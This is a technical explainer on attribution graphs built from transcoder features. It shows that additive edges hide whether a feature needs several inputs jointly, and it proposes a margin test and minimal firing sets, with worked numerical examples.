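# Thresholded transcoder features as hidden AND gates in attribution graphs

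## How transcoder features fire and what an attribution graph records

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model computes one output on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, which are units that stay at zero on most text and become active on something specific, such as a Polish surname or the last digit of a sum. Each edge is a number giving the amount that one active node adds to a later node's input. The method's current form dates from March 2025, when Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues applied it in *Circuit Tracing* to an 18-layer research model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior by its internal computations.

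The edges into a feature add up, but the feature activates only if the total passes a threshold. A feature may therefore need several of its inputs at once, as an AND gate does, while the graph shows only separate additive contributions. Calculating whether it does requires a few quantities, only some of which are kept in a displayed graph.

### The residual stream and the MLP

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token through a series of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads first copy information between token positions. Then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small neural network, processes each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable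 LLM Feature Circuits*, a layer does two additions:

x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_pre of the next layer = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The vector at any depth is therefore the token's embedding (its initial vector) plus everything that earlier components have added. Any linear measurement of that vector is a sum of one term per component, and attribution graphs rely on this.

MLPs make circuits hard to trace because their neurons apply a nonlinear function and a single neuron tends to activate on many unrelated concepts. An interpretable direction in an MLP's output usually combines many neurons, so tracing it back through them yields a circuit too large for a person to read.

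### Transcoders

A transcoder is a substitute for the MLP with far more units, very few of them active at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues, who trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, write it as

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input and TC(x) approximates the MLP's output. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc) and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec). A feature's pre-activation, h, is the dot product of its encoder vector with x, plus its entry in the encoder bias b_enc. The activation function ReLU turns h into the activation, and the transcoder adds the decoder vector, scaled by that activation, to its output. Training minimizes the squared error against the real MLP output plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most features at zero.

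A transcoder has the same equations as the better-known sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. This bridges the MLP's nonlinear step, so a researcher can directly connect features on either side of the MLP.

The version above is a per-layer transcoder: one for each MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, whose features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

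a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = sum over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′

The vector a^ℓ holds the activations of the features at layer ℓ, and ŷ^ℓ is the estimate of that layer's MLP output. A feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. One CLT feature can therefore replace near-duplicate features in many layers, which makes graphs smaller. However, CLTs are large. Those in *Circuit Tracing* had from 300,000 to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku. In a joint overview by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs generally beat per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 even at equal parameter counts, though not dramatically. The choice between CLTs and per-layer transcoders hardly matters for the threshold, since in both designs a single sum determines whether a feature fires.

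### ReLU, JumpReLU and the threshold

ReLU outputs h when h is positive and 0 otherwise. JumpReLU has an extra parameter for every feature, a learned threshold θ greater than zero:

JumpReLU(h) = h if h > θ, otherwise 0

If θ = 1, a JumpReLU feature outputs 0 for a pre-activation of 0.9 and 1.1 for a pre-activation of 1.1. ReLU would output 0.9 and 1.1. A JumpReLU feature never has an activation between 0 and θ, because its output jumps from 0 to θ at the threshold and equals the pre-activation h above it. The output when h = θ is a matter of convention. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets it to zero, which matches the usual description that the pre-activation must exceed the threshold.

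*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU to sparse autoencoders. A feature's pre-activation can be high when its concept is present and low, but sometimes still above zero, when the concept is absent. ReLU lets those false positives through. A more negative bias would remove them, but it would also shrink every genuine activation by the same amount. JumpReLU instead sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged.

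ReLU features have thresholds too, even though their θ is zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) rewrites the encoder bias of a ReLU unit as a threshold on the unit's input. Below the threshold the output is zero, and above it the output is proportional to the distance from the threshold. A ReLU feature with a bias of −3, for example, fires only when its input exceeds 3. So the CLT in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which uses ReLU on GPT-2 Small "for simplicity", can still have features that need several inputs together.

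TopK, a third commonly used activation function, keeps the K largest pre-activations on each token and zeroes the rest. A TopK feature has no fixed θ, because the pre-activation it needs to fire depends on the other features' pre-activations on the same token. Lindsey and colleagues consider all three reasonable choices and got their best CLTs with JumpReLU. The definitions below are for ReLU and JumpReLU.

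In the training method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, only tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the current threshold θ change it. Raising θ silences some borderline activations, which worsens the reconstruction but reduces a penalty on the number of active features. The threshold settles where the two effects balance. Ameisen and colleagues use a different penalty, so the exact balance differs in their CLTs, but their θ is also learned by training the transcoder, and it need not correspond to any threshold in the original MLP.

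### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP with its CLT reconstruction produces a replacement model that runs by itself but is only a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a set of test prompts. Reconstruction errors can compound from layer to layer.

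For attribution graphs they therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. They run the original model on that prompt and record its attention patterns (the weights with which each head mixes information from different token positions) and its normalization denominators (the numbers by which the model divides a vector to control its scale). Both depend nonlinearly on the residual stream, and the local model keeps them frozen at their recorded values. They also add a constant error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction.

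With these corrections, all activations and output scores match the original model's exactly on that prompt. The only nonlinear steps left are the activation functions, each applied to one feature's pre-activation, so everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear.

The exact match is guaranteed only at the recorded point. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and can diverge elsewhere, and they caution that the two models may still reach the same numbers by different mechanisms. Because attention patterns are frozen, no edge records a feature's influence on where an attention head attends, so the graph omits any conjunction that works through attention patterns.

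### Edges

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the candidate output tokens, whose scores are called logits. Between a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge is

A = a_s w

where a_s is the source's activation on this prompt and w is the virtual weight from s to t. The virtual weight is the amount by which the target's pre-activation rises per unit of source activation, with the frozen quantities held still. It sums over every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether the route stays in the residual stream or passes through attention heads. A source with activation 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 has an edge of 2. Embeddings and error terms have edges into features as well. Error terms have no incoming edges, since nothing in the graph explains them.

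Dunefsky and colleagues had earlier derived the simplest case, two features at the same token with no attention head between them. Their edge is the source feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is fixed after training. For paths through attention, the product also includes the attention weight on the current prompt. So the w of an attribution graph has a fixed part, from the residual stream, and a part that changes with the attention pattern.

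In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) infer from the fixed factor that if a main contributor to a feature is active again on another input, one can largely expect the feature to be active again too, unless new negative inputs have appeared. This holds when the contributor can clear the threshold alone. If it supplied only 70% of the required input on the first prompt, the target may not fire on the second, even if the contributor is just as active and there are no negative edges.

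The edges exactly decompose a feature's pre-activation, not its activation. Ameisen and colleagues describe the interactions between features as linear, then add that strictly it is the pre-activation that is linear in the activations of earlier features. Ge and colleagues likewise note that indirect effects need not be linear, since each node contains a ReLU gate. The step from pre-activation to activation happens inside the node, and no edge represents it.

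*Circuit Tracing* writes the decomposition as a formula in which h is the sum of the target's incoming edges. The printed formula sums the weights w, but it should sum the products A, because the paper defines an edge as a weight multiplied by its source activation.

### Biases, the effective threshold and the margin

The formula is complete only if the target receives input from nothing but its parents. As written, the CLT equations in *Circuit Tracing* meet this condition because they have no bias terms, but other published versions do have them. The general equations in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper on an open-source library for making attribution graphs, include an encoder bias and a decoder bias. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), on a library for training CLTs, gives each layer an encoder bias and each target layer a decoder bias.

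Dunefsky and colleagues state that their edge formula leaves out the constant encoder bias and assumes that the target is active, which lets them ignore the ReLU. Ge and colleagues define a node's activation as the ReLU of its summed edges, although their transcoder equation includes an encoder bias. Both simplifications are fine for ranking the contributors to an active feature, but they make it impossible to tell whether fewer contributors would have been enough to activate it, because that depends on the bias and the activation function.

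The encoder bias is added directly to h. Each decoder bias is a constant vector that the transcoder adds to the residual stream at some earlier layer, and its dot product with the target's encoder vector also becomes part of h. No feature node accounts for this amount, and neither does an error node if the error is the true MLP output minus the full reconstruction, decoder bias included, as the equations of Hanna and colleagues imply. The underlying model's own bias vectors act in the same way. An implementation could instead include decoder biases in the error terms, which would turn that part of the constant into an edge without changing h.

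Let b stand for all the input to the target that no parent supplies, and let A_i be the edge from parent i. Then

h = b + sum of the A_i

The target fires when h > θ. Moving b to the other side gives the same condition in terms of the edges alone: the A_i must sum to more than

τ = θ − b

This is the effective threshold, the total that the parents have to deliver. The margin is the amount by which the feature clears it:

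m = h − θ = (sum of the A_i) − τ

A positive margin means an active feature. A silent one has a margin of zero or less.

Suppose a JumpReLU feature has θ = 1, an encoder bias of −2, and +0.5 from decoder biases. Then b = −1.5 and τ = 2.5. Three parents with edges of 2.0, 1.2 and −0.3 contribute 2.9 in total, so the pre-activation and activation are both 1.4, and the margin is 0.4. Leaving out b would give a pre-activation of 2.9 and a margin of 1.9, nearly five times its true value.

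For an active ReLU feature, θ is zero, so the margin equals the activation. For an active JumpReLU feature, the margin is the activation minus θ, so a feature with a large activation can still have a small margin. The term b is constant only in that no parent's activation affects it on a given prompt. The encoder bias and θ are the same on every prompt, but the contribution of the decoder biases depends on the frozen normalization denominators and can change between prompts.

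### Pruning and normalization

About a hundred features are active at each token position in the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Before anyone studies it, an algorithm removes the parts with little influence on the output.

The pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total for the target, so that the incoming edges of each node sum to 1. In the example above, the three edges become shares of 57%, 34% and 9%. The algorithm then multiplies the shares along each path to the output, adds up all the paths, and weights the result by the probability of each candidate output token. This gives every node an influence score. The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying the edge's share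 by its target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that make up about 98% of the total. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable, and call the choice arbitrary.

The command-line defaults on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page are the same 0.8 and 0.98, with a maximum of 7,500 feature nodes. A code example by Hanna and colleagues uses 0.95 for edges, which discards somewhat more of them.

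The shares don't reflect the threshold. If the effective threshold in the example were 0.5 instead of 2.5, the three parents would still have shares of 57%, 34% and 9%, even though the feature would then fire on either positive parent alone. The shares also omit the sign, so the −0.3 that works against the feature is counted as support. An edge's score also depends on how much its target matters for the output, so pruning can remove an edge that the target needs in order to fire if the target has little influence.

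### What a displayed graph keeps

The pseudocode in *Circuit Tracing* returns the pruned graph with normalized edges, but graph files in circulation appear to keep the original edge weights. Neuronpedia, a public website where users create and share attribution graphs, describes the file format in its *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*. Each link has a weight, and the example weight is 12.96, while a normalized weight cannot exceed 1. Each node has a layer, a token position and a feature number, and may have an activation and an influence score. The format has no field for a threshold, a bias or a pre-activation.

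The missing pre-activation h matters little because it equals the activation for any active ReLU or JumpReLU feature. The other missing information has to come from the transcoder.

| Quantity | In the displayed graph? | Where else to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Edge A_i from a parent that survived pruning | Yes, as the link weight | Unpruned graph |
| Edge A_i from a parent that pruning removed | No | Unpruned graph |
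| Pre-activation h of an active target | Yes, if the file includes activations | Rerun of the transcoder on the prompt |
| Threshold θ | No | Transcoder parameters; zero for ReLU |
| Constant input b | No | h minus the sum of all unpruned edges |
| Effective threshold τ and margin m | No | Calculation from the rows above |

Computing the row for b requires the unpruned graph. If pruning had removed the edge of −0.3 in the example, the visible edges would sum to 3.2, and subtracting them from h = 1.4 would give −1.8 instead of the true constant, −1.5. On a real graph, pruning can remove hundreds of small edges, so the error could be much larger in either direction. The margin of an active feature is easier to compute because it requires only the activation and θ.

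An attribution graph includes only active features as nodes. A feature that received 2.4 units of input against an effective threshold of 2.5 is therefore missing from the graph, just like one that received none. To compute a silent feature's negative margin, a researcher has to run the transcoder on the prompt and read the pre-activation before the activation function sets it to zero.

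## Why additive edges cannot show that inputs are jointly necessary

Suppose a target feature has two parents, A and B, each with an edge of 3, and no constant input (b = 0). Its pre-activation is 6. If the target is a JumpReLU feature with θ = 5, it fires with an activation of 6. Without A, the pre-activation is 3, which is below the threshold, so the activation is 0. The same happens without B, so the feature fires only when both parents are active.

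If the threshold is lowered to θ = 2 and nothing else changes, the activation with both parents is still 6. Without A, the pre-activation is again 3, but that now exceeds the threshold. The feature fires with an activation of 3, and either parent alone is enough to activate it.

The attribution graphs for θ = 5 and θ = 2 are identical. Each has two edges of 3 into a node with an activation of 6. Any calculation that uses only the edges must give the same result for both, so it cannot classify one as AND and the other as OR. For example, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) computes a MassFlow score for image models that divides a node's credit among its positive edges in proportion to their size. This score gives each parent half the credit in both graphs. Adding the target's activation to the calculation doesn't help,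 because the two cases differ only in θ, which the graph omits.

### How an edge can exceed the activation

A ReLU feature can also need both parents. With the same two edges of 3 and b = −5, the pre-activation is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the activation is also 1. Removing either parent lowers the pre-activation to −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The effective threshold τ = θ − b is 5, the same as for the JumpReLU feature with θ = 5, so the two features fire on the same combinations of parents.

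| Active parents | JumpReLU, θ = 5, b = 0 | JumpReLU, θ = 2, b = 0 | ReLU, b = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only or B only | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 1 |

In the ReLU case, each edge is three times as large as the activation it helps to explain, because an edge is an amount added to the pre-activation, which also includes the bias of −5. The parents add 6 units in total, of which 5 offset the bias and 1 remains as activation. A supplied 3 of the 6 units of positive input, but it would be meaningless to say that it supplied 300% of the activation. A negative edge can have the same effect as a negative bias. For example, when b = 0, a parent with an edge of 3 and an inhibiting parent with an edge of −2 also leave an activation of 1.

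For a ReLU feature, subtracting the activation from the sum of the unpruned edges gives the effective threshold, here 6 − 1 = 5. This does not always work for a JumpReLU feature. With θ = 5, the edges sum to exactly the activation, as they would if there were no threshold.

### Whether a feature fires and how strongly

The θ = 2 feature is inactive with no active parents and fires with one or two, so its firing follows an OR. But its activation rises from 0 to 3 to 6, so the parents' contributions add. Calling the feature an OR gate therefore describes when it fires but not how large its activation is.

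*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats OR and addition as different gates. It uses a toy transformer in which two attention heads each output 1 and a function of their sum, x, determines the gate. The AND gate is ReLU(x − 1), the OR gate is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and the "ADDER" is ReLU(x). This OR gate outputs 1 whether one head is on or both. A single ReLU or JumpReLU feature cannot level off like this, because above its threshold the activation keeps rising with the input. So a transcoder feature that fires when either of two parents is active acts like an OR gate in whether it fires, but its activation still adds the parents' contributions.

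The strength can affect later features. Suppose the θ = 2 feature feeds a later feature with a virtual weight of 1 and an effective threshold of 4. If only A is active, the later feature receives 3 and stays inactive. If A and B are both active, it receives 6 and fires. The later feature therefore needs both A and B, even though the feature that first combines them fires for either one.

Features with the same firing rule can also differ in how strongly they activate. If A's edge grows from 3 to 4, the θ = 5 feature's activation rises from 6 to 7, while the ReLU feature's doubles from 1 to 2. An explanation of why a feature is active at all may therefore poorly explain why it is strongly active.

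### Contribution and counterfactual readings of an edge

An edge of 3 correctly gives A's contribution to the pre-activation h at any threshold. A counterfactual reading takes the edge as the amount the target would lose without A. This is also correct for the pre-activation, since removing A always lowers h by 3 when B and the frozen quantities are held fixed, but it is often wrong for the activation. Removing A lowers the activation by 6 for the θ = 5 feature, 3 for the θ = 2 feature and 1 for the ReLU feature, so the edge is too small in the first case, exact in the second and too large in the third.

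Published descriptions of the method differ in how carefully they separate the two quantities. Ameisen and colleagues write that a feature's activity is the sum of its input edges "(up to its activation threshold)". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) says without this qualification that freezing attention and normalization makes a feature's activation linear in the activations of earlier nodes. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) also describes the network's computation as linear in its units' activations. *ADAG* (2026), which traces circuits through MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, describes an edge as how much of the target's activation came from the source. In the ReLU example, that would mean 3 units of an activation of 1 came from A.

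These descriptions become accurate if one also freezes the activation function, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does explicitly. Freezing a ReLU means keeping it on or off, as it was on the recorded prompt, so an active feature outputs its input unchanged. But then removing A would give the ReLU feature an activation of −2, which no ReLU can produce. It would give the θ = 5 feature an activation of 3, which is also impossible because that feature's activation can never lie between 0 and 5.

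Ding and colleagues state the condition most clearly. Their transcoders use TopK, and their derivation of linear attribution assumes that the target is among the features selected on that input. Dunefsky and colleagues similarly assume that the target is active. But a test of necessity has to check whether the target is active, so it cannot assume this.

The same problem affects edges computed as derivatives. Reducing A's contribution by 0.5 lowers the activation by 0.5 at both θ = 5 and θ = 2, so the slope is the same. But the θ = 5 feature turns off once the reduction reaches 1, whereas the θ = 2 feature keeps responding in proportion until A's contribution is gone. A slope measured at the recorded point does not show how far away the threshold is. Comparing this distance, called the margin, with a parent's edge shows whether that parent is necessary.

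### Threshold logic

Depending on its value, a threshold can turn the same inputs into an AND or an OR, an idea that goes back at least to McCulloch and Pitts (1943). *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* models a neuron as an all-or-none unit that fires when enough of its synapses are excited at about the same time. Its first theorem shows how to write the neuron's firing as a logical statement. The neuron fires if no inhibitory input is active and every input is active in at least one set of excitatory inputs whose synapses together exceed the threshold. Leaving inhibition aside, this is an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each such set.

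In the two-parent example, each edge of 3 counts as three synapses. With a threshold of 5, only A and B together exceed it, so the rule is "A and B". With a threshold of 2, either parent alone also exceeds it, so the rule is "A or B". In general, two edges of 3 make an AND gate if the effective threshold is at least 3 and less than 6, and an OR gate if it is at least 0 and less than 3. Below 0, the feature fires without either parent, and at 6 or above, it never fires on these inputs.

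McCulloch and Pitts first assume that a single active inhibitory synapse blocks the neuron completely. They then prove that if inhibition raises the threshold instead, networks can still compute the same things, apart from differences in timing. Negative edges in an attribution graph act like a raised threshold. If a third parent adds an edge of −2 to the θ = 2 feature, A and B together give a pre-activation of 4, and the feature fires. Either one alone gives 1, which is too low, so the third parent has turned an OR into an AND on that prompt.

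Engineers later developed these ideas into a theory of circuit design called threshold logic. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) credits Muroga's 1971 formalization with methods for deciding whether a single threshold unit can compute a given logical function and, if it can, for finding the weights and threshold. The weights and threshold must be found together because neither determines the function alone.

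*Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) notes that when inputs are coded as −1 for false and +1 for true, the bias of a two-input AND or OR has the same magnitude as each weight. The two gates differ only in the sign of the bias. With weights of 1, x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive only if both inputs are true, and x₁ + x₂ + 1 is positive unless both are false. For ReLU units with inputs of 0 or 1, *Monotone Learning with Rectified Wire Networks* (2018) makes an AND of K inputs by subtracting K − 1 from their sum, which leaves 1 if all the inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The ReLU example with b = −5 is of this kind, but with inputs of 3 instead of 1.

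Trained networks can learn the same solution. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) compared the biases of neurons that had learned ANDs with those of neurons that had learned ORs, in networks with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons. The AND neurons had clearly negative biases on average, though somewhat smaller than the theory predicted, while the OR neurons had biases close to zero.

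Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to a language model's MLPs in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*. If a neuron's input weights are roughly the sum of several concept vectors, a mildly negative bias lets any one concept activate it, and a more negative bias requires two or more. Subtracting a concept's vector from the weights gives a NOT. For over 80% of the neurons in GPT-2 Small's first layer, they found a simple sum of token embeddings and attention outputs whose cosine similarity with the neuron's weights was at least 0.5. This supports their account of the weights but doesn't show which neurons are ANDs and which are ORs, because the comparison leaves out the bias.

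*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) finds that most trained models set each MLP neuron's threshold through its weight on a mean direction that is present throughout their internal vectors. This weight acts as a bias, so inspecting the bias parameter would not reveal the threshold in these models. The OPT family is an exception that does use the bias parameter.

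If transcoder features learn thresholds in this way, part of the threshold would appear in the attribution graph as edges. The ReLU example could have b = 0 and a third edge of −5, from a node that is active on almost every prompt. The graph would then contain the missing information, but the edge would look like inhibition by a node unrelated to the prompt's subject, and pruning might remove it.

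### Necessity on one prompt and rules over all inputs

In the θ = 5 example, A and B are both necessary on the recorded prompt, but this does not show that the feature computes "A and B" on all text.

One reason is that features vary in strength, unlike the all-or-none neurons of McCulloch and Pitts. If A is twice as active on another prompt and its virtual weight is unchanged, its edge doubles to 6, and the target fires without B. B is therefore necessary when A is moderately active, but not when A is strongly active.

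Other parents may also be inactive on the recorded prompt. Suppose a parent C can also supply an edge of 3. Then the target fires when any two of A, B and C are active, but a graph for a prompt with only A and B active would make it look like an AND of those two. On a prompt with all three active, the pre-activation is 9, and removing any one parent leaves 6, which still exceeds θ. No single parent is necessary on that prompt, even though the feature's weights and threshold are the same.

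A test on one prompt can show that a parent was necessary on that prompt, but showing that a feature is an AND gate takes evidence from inputs where the parents appear separately and at different strengths. A parent can also matter without being necessary. Ameisen and colleagues call necessity a "somewhat restrictive notion" because they often see several mechanisms contributing in parallel. In the θ = 2 example, each parent supplies half of the activation, but neither is necessary.

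### The case for linear edges

Ameisen and colleagues chose linear edges on the grounds that linearity makes attribution "a well-defined, principled operation". A contributes 3 to the pre-activation whether or not B is present, but its effect on the activation depends on the order in which the inputs are removed. For the θ = 5 feature, removing A first lowers the activation by 6, and removing B afterward changes nothing. In the opposite order, removing B causes the whole drop. Any method that divides the activation among inputs therefore needs a rule for sharing a joint effect, and different rules can give different answers. Linear edges need no such rule because they describe only the pre-activation, and they describe it exactly for the local replacement model.

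Additive edges also take little compute to find. One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into a target, so the compute for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. In a ten-token prompt with a hundred active features per token, a late target could have nearly 1,000 parents, a manageable number. But those parents form about 500,000 pairs, and larger combinations are far more numerous. Drawing an extra link for every pair would make the graph unusable. Ameisen and colleagues describe similar quadratic growth in attributing attention patterns to pairs of features.

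The graph cannot be run as a model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) builds attribution graphs from components of a model's weights instead of transcoder features, and distinguishes explaining such a graph from explaining the computation itself. The model's output cannot be calculated from the attributions alone, though the paper describes the graphs as a useful picture of how information flows. In the two-parent example, someone who learned that A's edge had fallen from 3 to 1.5 could work out that the pre-activation was now 4.5, but would need to know θ to tell whether the activation was 4.5 or 0.

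Still, linear graphs predict the effects of removal fairly well overall. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the relative change in later features' activations. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72, where 1 means identical ordering. This is good evidence for using edges to choose which features to investigate, but much weaker evidence about any particular target, because the influence score ignores the threshold. In the two-parent example, A's influence on the target is 0.5 at both thresholds, but removing A eliminates all of the target's activation at θ = 5 and half of it at θ = 2.

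## Recognizing a conjunction from edge sizes and the pre-activation margin

In the two-parent example, the θ = 5 and θ = 2 features both have edges of 3, but their margins are 1 and 4. Each edge exceeds the margin for θ = 5 but not for θ = 2, so comparing edges with the margin distinguishes two features that look identical in the graph.

### The margin test

Removing parent i, with everything else held fixed, lowers the target's pre-activation from h to h − A_i and its margin from m to m − A_i. The target fires only when its margin is positive, so the removal silences an active target exactly when

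A_i ≥ m

A parent that satisfies this inequality is necessary for the target to activate on the prompt. If two or more parents satisfy it, the target is a conjunction on that prompt, because removing any one of them deactivates it.

For a ReLU feature, any edge at least as large as the target's activation comes from a necessary parent. Pruning can hide a necessary parent, but it doesn't change which of the visible parents count as necessary, because the margin of an active feature depends only on its activation and θ.

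A conjunction of many parents needs a margin that is small relative to their combined input. If k parents are each necessary, each of their edges is at least the margin m, so the edges sum to at least km. With ten necessary parents, the margin is at most a tenth of that sum.

This test follows from the edge formula, but no published work appears to apply it to attribution graphs, and nobody has validated it as a way to detect conjunctions in a real model. Published methods for identifying gates, such as the one in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use interventions instead of margins.

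The test also doesn't apply to TopK transcoders, which have no fixed θ. A researcher could compare h with the largest pre-activation that TopK discarded, but removing a parent can change that value too, since the parent may contribute to the competing features.

### Minimal firing sets

The same reasoning applies to groups of parents. Removing several parents together silences the target when their edges sum to at least m. A group can activate the target by itself when its edges sum to more than τ. A minimal firing set is a group that can activate the target by itself but can't if any member is removed. With positive edges, the list of all minimal firing sets gives the complete firing rule for these parents at their recorded strengths. This rule is an OR of ANDs, as in the theorem of McCulloch and Pitts. A parent is necessary if it belongs to every set on the list.

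Suppose a target has an effective threshold of 6.5 and four parents, p1 to p4, with edges of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The edges sum to 10, so the margin is 3.5. Only p1's edge exceeds the margin, so p1 is the only parent whose removal alone silences the target. Without p2, for example, the remaining edges sum to 7, which is still above the threshold, so the target fires.

| Active parents | Sum of edges | Does the target fire? |
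|---|---|---|
| p1, p2 | 7 | Yes |
| p1, p3, p4 | 7 | Yes |
| p1, p3 | 6 | No |
| p1, p4 | 5 | No |
| p2, p3, p4 | 6 | No |

The minimal firing sets are {p1, p2} and {p1, p3, p4}, so the rule is p1 AND (p2 OR (p3 AND p4)). The rule shows which combinations of parents are sufficient for the feature to fire but, unlike Shapley values, does not divide credit among the parents.

The example has only one necessary parent, yet no parent can activate the target alone, since the largest edge is 4. So a target can need inputs jointly without having two necessary parents, although having two does prove a conjunction. Comparing each edge with τ identifies these other cases, because if no single edge exceeds τ, the target needs at least two parents to activate. This check requires the unpruned edges, because τ depends on b.

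Whether an input is necessary also depends on which other inputs are active. While p2 is active, removing both p3 and p4 leaves a pre-activation of 7, and the target still fires. Without p2, the margin falls to 0.5, and p3 and p4 each become necessary.

The activation function affects how easy it is to see that p1 is necessary. If the target is a ReLU feature with b = −6.5, its activation is 3.5, which is smaller than p1's edge of 4. A JumpReLU feature with θ = 2 and b = −4.5 has the same effective threshold and margin, but its activation is 5.5. Anyone who compared the edges with this activation, without subtracting θ, would wrongly conclude that no parent was necessary.

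### The procedure

1. Run the transcoder on the prompt, read the target's pre-activation and threshold, and calculate m = h − θ.
2. Take all the edges into the target from the unpruned graph. Add together the edges of parents that represent the same thing.
3. Mark every parent or group whose edge is at least m as necessary. Two or more make the target a conjunction on this prompt.
4. Add up the positive edges and subtract m. The result is the total that the positive parents must exceed while any negative parents stay as recorded, and it equals τ if there are no negative edges. If it is at least zero and no single positive edge exceeds it, the target needs at least two parents.
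5. Sort the positive edges from largest to smallest and add them up until the sum exceeds the total from step 4. The parents added so far are a smallest possible firing set.
6. If there are few parents or groups, list all the minimal firing sets to get the full rule.
7. Remove parents in the model itself, separately and together, to check the result.

In the four-parent example, step 5 adds 4 and 3, passes 6.5, and returns {p1, p2}.

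Step 5 comes from research on explaining classifiers. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) proves that taking the largest contributions first always finds a smallest set of input values that guarantees a linear classifier's decision, in about the time it takes to sort the inputs. The paper's quantities correspond closely to those of an attribution graph. The slack by which the classifier's score exceeds zero is the margin, the amount each input value adds over its least favorable alternative is the edge, and the total the chosen inputs must exceed is the effective threshold.

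Their running example is a classifier that guesses a radio listener's age group from the stations they like. For one listener classified as young, the slack is 2.56 and the four contributions are 6.43, 5.90, 0.00 and 2.49. Only the first two exceed the slack, so the margin test marks two inputs as necessary: the listener likes station 1 and dislikes station 2. The 2.49 contribution is just below the slack. The two necessary inputs are also sufficient, because their contributions sum to 12.33 and the required total is 12.26, so this decision is a plain AND of those two inputs.

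*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes "subset" algorithms, which search for minimal firing sets to turn a trained network into readable rules. For each unit, the algorithm checks whether any single incoming link has enough weight to exceed the unit's bias, then tries larger groups, and finally discards rules that a shorter rule makes redundant. It assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off, so a link contributes either its whole weight or nothing. For transcoder features, edges must replace weights, and the resulting rule holds only at the strengths recorded on one prompt.

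### Weighted voting games

Weighted voting games use the same arithmetic. Each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. The usual notation lists the quota first, so the four-parent example is [7; 4, 3, 2, 1]. The quota is 7 because a whole-number total exceeds 6.5 exactly when it reaches 7.

| Voting game | Attribution graph |
|---|---|
| Votes of player i | Edge A_i |
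| Quota | Effective threshold τ |
| Minimal winning coalition | Minimal firing set |
| Player with a veto | Necessary parent |
| Dummy (a player who never affects the result) | Parent in no minimal firing set |

Aziz (2008), in *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games*, shows that a player has a veto exactly when all the other players together fall short of the quota. This is the margin test in another form, and it needs only one pass through the players. But Aziz also cites a proof that identifying dummies is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

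The United Nations Security Council is a voting game with both necessary and interchangeable players. *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) describes its rule: a proposal needs all five permanent members, who have vetoes, and any four of the ten elected members. The rule is equivalent to giving each permanent member 7 votes and each elected member 1, with a quota of 39. No single elected member is necessary, but the permanent members cannot pass anything without four of them. A feature could likewise have a few necessary parents and also need some minimum number of weaker ones. A reader who looked only for necessary parents would miss the second requirement.

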